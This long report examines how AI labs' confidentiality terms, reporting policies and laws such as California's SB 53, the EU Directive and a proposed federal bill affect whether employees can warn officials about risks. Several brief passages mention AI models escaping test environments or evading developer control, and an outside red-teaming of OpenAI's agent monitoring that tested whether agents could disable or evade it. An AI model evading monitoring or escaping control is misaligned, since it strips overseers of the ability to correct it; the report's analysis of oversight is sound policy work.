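- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements allegedly broke the law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

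The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, asked the SEC to make companies tell all current and former staff that the improper terms were void, and to fine companies even if they had already corrected the terms. The site that published this account also sells a book by Kohn, so the account is more reliable on what the complaint alleged than on how strong the complaint was.

The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a). As Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) explains, the rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. It can apply to private as well as publicly traded companies. But it protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so a company could comply with it and still forbid former employees to tell a newspaper that its safety testing was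 poor.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Even if it did, an employee who read both the policy and a restrictive contract might reasonably have worried more about the contract.

Five senators pressed OpenAI on this point in a letter on July 22. On July 31 Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees. The next day Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, asked for copies of the revised agreements. Grassley (2024) also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and how OpenAI had responded. Refusals would have been strong evidence that the consent rule had kept information from the government, but a lack of refusals would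 have been harder to interpret, because employees might have been too afraid to ask.

On August 8 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked OpenAI which document would prevail if its employee handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. They requested the messages telling staff about the changes. They also asked how many reports the company's anonymous hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had been punished for using it. Warren's office said they were asking because of a "discrepancy" between Altman's public comments and reports of what OpenAI had done.

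These letters are fairly good evidence that some legislators had stopped taking OpenAI's assurances at face value and wanted the actual documents and numbers. But Grassley wrote that he had been warning about restrictive agreements for more than a decade, so the affair probably confirmed an old suspicion of corporate secrecy as much as it created a new one about OpenAI. Warren and Trahan quoted Altman's own warnings about the dangers of AI as a reason to want stronger protection for staff, so the legislators were not rejecting what the company had told them about those dangers.

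The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over OpenAI's contracts. It may have looked into them privately and found nothing it wanted to pursue, or it may never have opened an investigation. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a separate SEC investigation, which came after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and said he had not been consistently candid.

The SEC has continued to use the rule against other companies. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that allowed former staff to take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower payment. The fourth allegation against OpenAI concerned a similar term, so the complaint at least relied on a theory the SEC accepts. However, the Foot Locker case ended in a settlement and is not evidence of what OpenAI's contracts required.

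### What the labs' rules now allow

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. By late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that supports lab insiders and campaigns for companies to publish these policies.

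| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff may report, and to whom | Misconduct and safety concerns, to managers, compliance staff or government authorities | Suspected breaches of the company's main safety policy, to a designated officer or the president | No published policy |
| Non-disparagement terms | Voided in 2024, except mutual ones, according to the company | No longer routine; mutual ones remain in force | A lifetime clause, which Google has told UK staff it will not enforce against leavers |
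| Anonymous reporting | Yes | Yes | No published policy |
| Personal posts | No specific rule in the policy, but leaking confidential information is misconduct | Outside the scope of the published policy | The lifetime clause covers criticism |
| What outsiders can check | The policy's text, but not how well it works | The text of one policy; the company promises external reviews | Mostly what current and former staff reveal |

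Outsiders can check even less at Meta and xAI, where no published policy shows whom staff may tell, whether they can do so anonymously or how the company treats their personal posts. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, xAI said it kept its policy private because it applied only to employees, although such a policy also affects what everyone else hears from them.

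OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report concerns to outside authorities, including the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. It promises to protect anyone who reports in good faith from retaliation. It treats "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union notes that the law may protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

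What officials conclude from silence should therefore depend on where they work. If OpenAI's staff know and trust the policy, California's attorney general can be somewhat reassured by receiving no reports. A legislator who sees nothing in the newspapers should be much less reassured, because staff could have reported a problem confidentially to an agency that hasn't told anyone. It isn't clear that the policy covers CAISI, the federal testing body, which understands the models well but does not enforce laws.

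OpenAI's earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed staff to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline. The new version gives the compliance team the central role and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category that can be escalated to a board committee. AIWI regards this as progress, partly because a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company, not the person who reports. It found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. But the policy has no appeals process and does not commit OpenAI to publishing figures on how staff use it, and AIWI doubts that an employee could enforce all of the policy's promises in court.

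Anthropic's published policy covers a narrower set of complaints. Staff can use an outside service to anonymously report suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it has committed to as its models become more capable. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not released. It also credits Anthropic with being the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its whistleblowing system. If the company published the results, officials could see whether staff were using the channel and what happened to those who did.

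Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, wrote in an online forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had since decided this was a mistake. Anyone who had signed such an agreement was now free to say so. Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements, so a few people may still be bound, but officials can ask them whether they signed one.

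In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned over Google's cloud computing contract with Israel. She criticised the company publicly despite having signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori had always been prepared to be fired but saw being sued by Google as a different kind of risk. In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who criticised Google after leaving.

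That promise probably makes some people more willing to speak. But Google promised not to use the clause, rather than to remove it, and made the promise to UK staff, so an engineer in California might not want to rely on it. Liguori also described limits on discussion inside the company. She said that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting, and that articles she posted in internal channels disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", because of a rule against "aggressive language". If her account is right, colleagues who might have shared her concerns had fewer chances to learn about them.

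### Rules and what happens to people who test them

Employees deciding whether to speak probably care less about a policy's wording than about what happened to the last person who tried. One case they can consider is from autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with independent evaluators. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers denied it and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

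*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch (2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, makes the fullest case against OpenAI. It discusses three researchers. Tomek Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator. Mikita Balesni reported being told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Jasmine Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch leads AIWI, so the article and AIWI's assessments of the labs aren't independent of each other.

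An outsider can't settle this dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it couldn't explain without revealing more. But the case exposes a gap in its policy, which protects reports to government authorities but doesn't give the same protection to conversations with private evaluators, who are among the few outsiders able to understand a technical warning. Whoever is right, employees who talk to evaluators for work now have a reason to be more careful, so officials can infer less from those employees' silence.

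Anonymous channels are meant to reduce this fear. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involved people who had first reported inside their company. But about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers also began internally, so most retaliation would fall on internal reporters even if their route were no more dangerous. The difference suggests that going straight to the authorities is somewhat safer, but the two figures describe different groups of people and can't give a reliable estimate of how much.

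### Research that a lab doesn't publish

Governments also rely on the labs' research, including studies of how AI affects jobs. A lab can let its staff express opinions and still decide which of their findings to release.

WIRED, citing four anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reproduces the start of the WIRED article, the sources said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing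 Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Its statement, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, called the team's work "rigorous analysis" that covers disruption as well as benefits. Shortly after Cunningham left, Kwon wrote in a memo that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Kwon argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it was putting AI into the world itself, and that people expected it to take responsibility for the results.

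The memo could have come from a manager who wanted to bury bad news or from one who sincerely thought that a company causing a problem should offer to fix it. Cunningham's message is good evidence that at least one researcher felt the pressure, because Cunningham had direct access to the team's work and wrote for colleagues who would have noticed an obvious falsehood. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed any particular result. A list of completed studies, with the reasons for not releasing some of them, would be much more useful for judging that.

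Even mild filtering of what a lab publishes can make its findings much weaker evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is causing serious job losses. A study has a 90% chance of finding no serious losses if there are none, and a 30% chance of missing them if they exist. If the lab announces one study in advance and it finds no serious losses, the official's estimate should fall from 50% to 25%. If the lab instead quietly runs five independent studies and publishes one that finds no serious losses, the result is much less informative. Even if the losses are real, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of the five studies will miss them. The official's estimate should then fall only to about 45%, although the published study may be honest and competently done.

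A lab could register its studies publicly before it knows the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Officials could then see which studies were never published, and the lab could still argue about what the findings meant.

### The companies' case for limits

Labs have good reasons to restrict some of what their employees disclose. When OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy, it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and argued that the technology's importance to national security made secrecy more necessary. An engineer who posted the details of a new training method could help a rival company or a hostile government. One who described exactly how a model had escaped its test environment might help someone reproduce the escape.

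These reasons support a confidentiality rule, which protects particular information, but a non-disparagement clause also forbids criticism that reveals no secrets. When Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety research, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The remark embarrassed OpenAI but would not have helped anyone copy a model. A lab can protect its secrets by listing what staff may not reveal, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and ways around safeguards, and still leave staff free to criticise everything else.

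Sometimes an employee can't give a warning without revealing confidential information. For example, they may be unable to show that a safeguard is weak without explaining how to defeat it. A confidential report to an authority solves most of this problem, if the authority has people who can understand the report. Employees who aren't sure whether their worry is justified can use a service run by AIWI to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without giving away confidential information.

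Securities law provides another reason for caution. Companies preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, have to be careful about what they tell investors, and an employee's post about revenue or an unreleased model could mislead investors or give some of them an unfair advantage. A rule about financial information and unannounced products would deal with this without a lifetime ban on criticism, and parts of the rule could expire after the sale.

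A company may also want to give officials one clear message. Government staff have limited time, and a junior engineer's guess could confuse them if they took it for the company's position. The company can name the people who speak for it and ask everyone else to say that their views are their own. This reason doesn't apply to former employees, because they no longer represent the company.

The best argument for non-disparagement clauses is probably that both sides may want them. The company pays severance in return for a quiet departure, and the employee may get a promise that former bosses won't criticize them to future employers. But officials and the public weren't part of the agreement, and they lose information that might have mattered to them. An exception for safety concerns would preserve most of what the two sides wanted. So would a rule that neither side may keep the clause's existence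 secret, but then officials would only know to discount the employee's silence. They still wouldn't hear the concern itself.

Silence would keep some of its value as evidence under narrower limits. Suppose a confidentiality rule stopped a third of the people who would otherwise have spoken up, so that the chance of hearing from somebody fell from 60% to 40% if the official's suspicion was right, and from 20% to about 13% if it was wrong. Silence would then reduce that suspicion from 20% to about 15%, compared with 11% if staff had no restrictions and 19.5% under a broad gag.

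Labs that want officials to believe them could also gain by lifting a gag voluntarily. In the example, lifting the gag raises the chance of a public accusation from 5% to 60% at a lab with a serious hidden problem, and from 2% to 20% at a lab without one. The added risk is about three times as large for the lab with the problem, so a lab's decision to lift the gag is some evidence that it has less to hide. This works only if staff can rely on the lab having given up its power to punish critics, and outsiders can check that it has. The lab could, for example, sign releases with former employees and publish its standard contracts. A lab that only promises not to enforce a clause can change its mind when somebody says something damaging.

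## Reporting to the authorities under legal protection

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for making certain reports. A lab can't withdraw this protection, as it could a promise not to punish its critics. Each law covers only some employees, subjects and recipients. Most protect an engineer who writes to a regulator but not one who posts the same words on X.

### What counts as whistleblowing

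A whistleblower must be an insider who learned the information through their work, so a journalist who finds the same fact is not one. The disclosure must concern something the organisation has done or plans to do, or a danger it is creating. It must also reach people who can act on it, so complaining to a friend with no power over the lab doesn't count.

An employee is dissenting if they accept the facts but think a launch date is too early. A leaker passes on confidential material without permission. The leak may also be whistleblowing if the material reveals a danger, but not if it reveals only the name of the next model. A forecaster estimates what will happen.

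If a lab records a failed biology test as a pass, an engineer who sends the test log to California's attorney general is clearly whistleblowing. Posting the log on X would arguably be whistleblowing too, since the public can put pressure on a lab, but the engineer would have much less legal protection.

If a lab stops monitoring a model during training to save time, and no law forbids this, an engineer who tells an authority about it and explains what the model could do unobserved is still a whistleblower, because they are disclosing a danger. If the engineer says only that the lab should slow down, they are dissenting, because the authority learns nothing new about what the lab is doing.

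A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% is making a forecast. An authority can ask for the reasons, but it can't investigate a personal probability. But if the lab's unpublished risk assessment gave the 10% figure while its executives told the government that the danger was negligible, a researcher who handed over that assessment would be a whistleblower. This would be true even if 10% turned out to be far too high, because the authority would have learned that the executives were misrepresenting what the company believed.

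### California's SB 53

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California law matters to their staff. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The California AI law's special protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of a safety team would normally qualify, but an engineer who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did, might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

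A covered employee may report that the lab has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so the law can protect someone who turns out to be wrong. But the bar for a catastrophe is high. There must be a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

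- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing, and she denies the misconduct it accused her of. Whoever is right, harm to children across thousands of separate conversations would probably not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because it would not come from a single incident.

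SB 53 also turns some of the labs' promises into legal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A safety researcher who sees a lab ignore its framework can therefore report a violation without proving that anyone was in danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. Still, officials have somewhat more reason to believe a lab's promise when the people most likely to see the lab break it are legally protected if they report it.

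SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists, outside evaluators or the public. If a safety researcher posted on X that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, SB 53 would not protect the post, even if the claim was true. If the researcher had also told the attorney general, the lab still could not punish the researcher for that report. Other laws may protect some posts, such as colleagues' joint complaints about their working conditions.

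An older section of California's labour code protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government, even if they don't work on safety. It would cover a report that their lab had violated SB 53, though not a warning about something dangerous but legal.

Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. If the company follows these rules, its directors could not credibly claim later that nobody told them about the reports.

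An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This burden matters because employers can often point to another reason for a dismissal, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether that was the real one.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws but does not appear to have displaced SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order did not itself invalidate any of these laws. The order led to a Justice Department task force that challenges them in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit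 against Colorado's AI law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, which notes that attempts to override state laws through Congress had so far failed.

Congress has kept trying to override state AI laws. A House draft from June 2026 would preempt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state laws, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

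### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, the day the Commission began enforcing the Act.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, already had an encrypted reporting tool for insiders. Its general complaint tool is separate and open to any person or organisation, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. Whistleblowers can track their report and answer further questions anonymously, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The office should tell them what it is doing within three months, or six in exceptional cases, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains.

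More people can use the tool than the Directive protects. AIWI tells insiders that employees, contractors and suppliers may all report, but protection from retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a file, but the Directive probably wouldn't help if the lab found out and fired them. Google DeepMind's staff in London would have to rely mainly on Britain's own whistleblower law, because Britain has left the EU.

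The Directive protects people who go public in some cases, such as when they have reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action by the deadline, or when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. An engineer in Paris who told the AI Office about a falsified safety test might therefore be protected if they posted about it on X after the office had done nothing for three months. An engineer who posted first, about a problem that was not urgent, probably would not be protected. American federal action has not changed this.

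### The proposed federal law

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, but it has not become law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors in any role, including pretraining engineers as well as safety researchers.

Under the bill, employees could report violations of federal law and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, and people inside the company with the power to address the problem, but not a post on X. It is unclear whether reports to CAISI would be protected, since it tests models but doesn't regulate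 anyone.

An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back with double back pay. They would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights, including exit agreements like the ones OpenAI used to have.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the lab had handled it badly, and that a lab could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The burden may be lighter than they argue, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation. But the lab could still argue that the belief was unreasonable, and an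 engineer deciding whether to speak would not know whether a court would agree.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House draft that would preempt state laws, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), also has a section on AI whistleblowers. One of the draft's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, pressed OpenAI about its employment contracts in 2024. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these protections by early December 2026.

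### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but legislators have not yet regulated many of the things that worry lab employees. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen that an OpenAI model would escape its test environment and hack Hugging Face, and had warned a government body. They find it unclear whether existing law would have protected that person.

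One argument for protecting only reports of illegal acts is that a court can compare what a company did with what a statute says, whereas people can disagree about what is dangerous. A law that protected every report made out of sincere fear could also let an employee with unusual views hand over trade secrets.

For decades, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act has protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. They name New York as the one state whose general whistleblower law protects more than reports of illegality. The federal act would presumably protect a CAISI scientist who reported a dangerous model, but it does not cover engineers at the labs.

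The table applies each law to the three earlier examples, assuming that the speaker is a safety researcher whom the law covers.

| | SB 53 (in force) | EU Directive (in force) | Federal bill (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an authority about a falsified test | Yes, if the lab used the result to mislead people about catastrophic risk | Yes, if it breaches the AI Act | Yes, if it broke federal law or hid a substantial and specific danger |
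| Telling an authority about a lawful but dangerous training run | Only if it could cause a catastrophe as the act defines it | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, if the lab failed to respond appropriately |
| Telling an authority a personal estimate of extinction risk | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Posting on X | No | Sometimes, for a breach | No |

The difference between the laws also affects what officials can infer when staff report nothing. If California's attorney general receives no reports from a lab's staff, that is some evidence that the lab hasn't broken its safety framework, but much weaker evidence that it isn't doing something new and dangerous. Staff outside the safety teams have no special protection for reporting such dangers, and safety staff have it only for dangers on a very large scale.

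Federal preemption of state law could create another gap in protection. The federal bill covers violations of federal law, so a researcher who reported only a breach of a state safety rule might not qualify for protection. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its ban on misleading statements about risk, some conduct that California staff can now report as illegal would become legal.

### What a confidential report adds

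An authority that receives a confidential report can get documents that an employee could not safely post, such as test logs that contain trade secrets. It can also ask questions. If an engineer saw five test runs in the logs, an investigator could ask whether four of them had crashed, while an official who read the engineer's accusation on X would have to guess.

Confidential reports attract fewer people who want attention, because the reports aren't made public. But an anonymous report is usually less risky for its author than a public accusation, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity. Someone with a grudge could send one quite safely. The authority should therefore rely more on the documents and the answers to its questions than on the fact that somebody came forward.

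The main disadvantage of reporting to an authority is that it may do nothing. Press reports led OpenAI to change its exit papers within days, but the complaint to the SEC does not appear to have led to any public action in more than two years, though the SEC may have had good reasons.

Colleagues can't correct a report they don't know about. If an engineer misreads a chart and posts about it, someone else on the team may point out the mistake within an hour. An investigator who receives the same claim in a confidential report has to find someone who can spot the mistake, possibly without revealing who made the report.

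Confidentiality also limits whose trust the report can change. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, so an attorney general might stop believing a lab while legislators who don't know about the report keep repeating the lab's assurances. The law lets the attorney general share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and requires an anonymised annual summary from January 2027. The summary could show whether staff are using the law, but probably not which lab they were worried about.

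### Testimony under oath

Sworn testimony to a legislature is public, like an online post, but it also lets officials ask follow-up questions, as they can with a confidential report. On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, and Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board when it removed Sam Altman.

Saunders told the senators that for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's security to steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the company had put fast releases ahead of rigour, and that artificial general intelligence (AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work) might be only three years away.

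Saunders's statement about security was the best evidence of the three. He had worked inside the systems, the claim was specific, and OpenAI had records that could have contradicted it. The senators could not check those records during the hearing, but they knew what to ask for. The oath added much less to his forecast, because a wrong forecast is not a lie if the witness believed it.

Toner's evidence dealt more with labs' goals and whether they will keep their promises. She told the senators that many people outside the industry dismissed talk of artificial general intelligence as hype, while the companies treated building it as a serious goal. She also said her time on the board taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake. A senator who believed both witnesses would have had more reason to take OpenAI's warnings about AI seriously and to doubt its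 assurances.

Eight months later Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican at the time of the hearing, co-sponsored Grassley's bill. It would protect people who report the kind of security weakness Saunders had described. The hearing may have influenced Hawley's decision, but he was already a harsh critic of technology companies, and Grassley had worked on whistleblower laws for decades. The bill might not protect someone in Toner's position, because it covers employees and contractors, and a company director may be neither.

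### Letting someone in to check

Even a truthful witness can give an official only one person's account. The official can learn much more if someone independent can inspect the lab.

In summer 2026 OpenAI let two people from outside the company examine the system that monitors its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three-week exercise by one employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and the configuration of the monitoring system, and interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring.

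METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff, and published an account in October. OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). Officials can therefore be more confident that the weaknesses existed in July than that OpenAI has fixed them.

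The exercise does not appear to have started with a staff complaint, but reviewers with the same kind of access could test one. As an invented example, suppose an engineer's warning raises an official's estimate that a lab's monitoring has a serious gap from 20% to 43%. Reviewers have a 90% chance of finding the gap if it exists and a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one if it doesn't. If they report a gap, the official's estimate should rise to about 93%. If they find nothing, it should fall to about 7%, below the original 20%. A good review can therefore clear a lab as well as confirm an accusation, so an honest lab has a reason to allow one.

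Invited reviewers depend on the lab, which decides whom to admit, what to show them and whether to have them back. Rein and Kaufman's exercise covered OpenAI's system through July 21 and did not evaluate changes the company was already making.

The law also gives little protection to the people involved in such reviews. Gitau and colleagues point out that outside evaluators usually work for their own organisation and have no employment contract with the lab, so the federal bill would not clearly protect them if they disclosed what they saw there. They propose protecting anyone a lab gives access to under a written agreement. SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators among the people to whom lab staff may report, so a lab researcher who confides in one takes a risk.

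If an engineer warned CAISI about an unreleased model that broke no law, CAISI might need the lab's permission to examine it. An authority with its own powers, such as the European Commission, depends less on the lab's goodwill.

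## Resigning in public

Employees who think their company is doing something dangerous can stay and object, or they can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called objecting "voice" and leaving "exit", and studied how each affects the other. Managers learn from an exit only that somebody is unhappy. Voice also gives them the reasons, and they pay more attention to it if they think the speaker might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

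A public resignation combines exit and voice. The employee gives up a salary and perhaps shares, which makes the statement more credible, and the company can no longer threaten to fire them. But the employee also loses access to inside information. Someone who resigns today knows a lot about the lab's newest model, but the lab may replace it within months.

Hirschman also noticed that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move their child out of a bad state school still have to live among badly educated people. Similarly, employees who fear that their lab will build something that kills everyone can't escape the danger by resigning. They may leave because they don't want to take part, or because they think they can do more from outside to prevent it.

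### Jan Leike leaves OpenAI

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this problem 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

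Leike's complaint was mainly about OpenAI's promise of computing power for the team he had led, and the company's own records could show how much the team had received. In July 2024, when five senators wrote to OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers, they also asked whether it would honour the 20% commitment. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, then said publicly that the 20% was for safety efforts across the whole company. This was a broader purpose than the one in the original announcement, which made the commitment easier to meet.

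Leike probably lost less by resigning than he might have, because he joined Anthropic later the same month. An official could reasonably have wondered whether he was helping a rival. But his complaint about computing power was specific enough that a senator could ask OpenAI for the figures, so its value didn't depend much on his motives.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade "is not a marketing stunt."

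Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted the post alongside the usual criticism that the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that suit them. Coxon's accusation is nearly the opposite, and if he is right, an official who discounts a chief executive's public warning as hype should perhaps assume instead that the executive is more worried than the warning suggests.

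His criticism of the labs' safety work was narrower than many of the headlines. He thought the work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

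Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

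Hubinger, Marks and Benton replied without resigning from Anthropic, so they kept their access but risked annoying an employer that was preparing to sell shares to the public. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, so the researchers were not obviously defying him. Their posts were therefore less risky for them than they would have been at a company whose leaders dismissed the danger.

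A regulator might want to check Marks's remark about seniority with an anonymous survey. Senior staff usually see more of the company's plans and own more of its shares, so it would be striking if they were the most frightened. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety, so seniority might partly reflect how worried people already were when they joined.

### What Coxon's resignation showed

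Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. An official could still easily take his resignation as evidence that the company had already done something unsafe.

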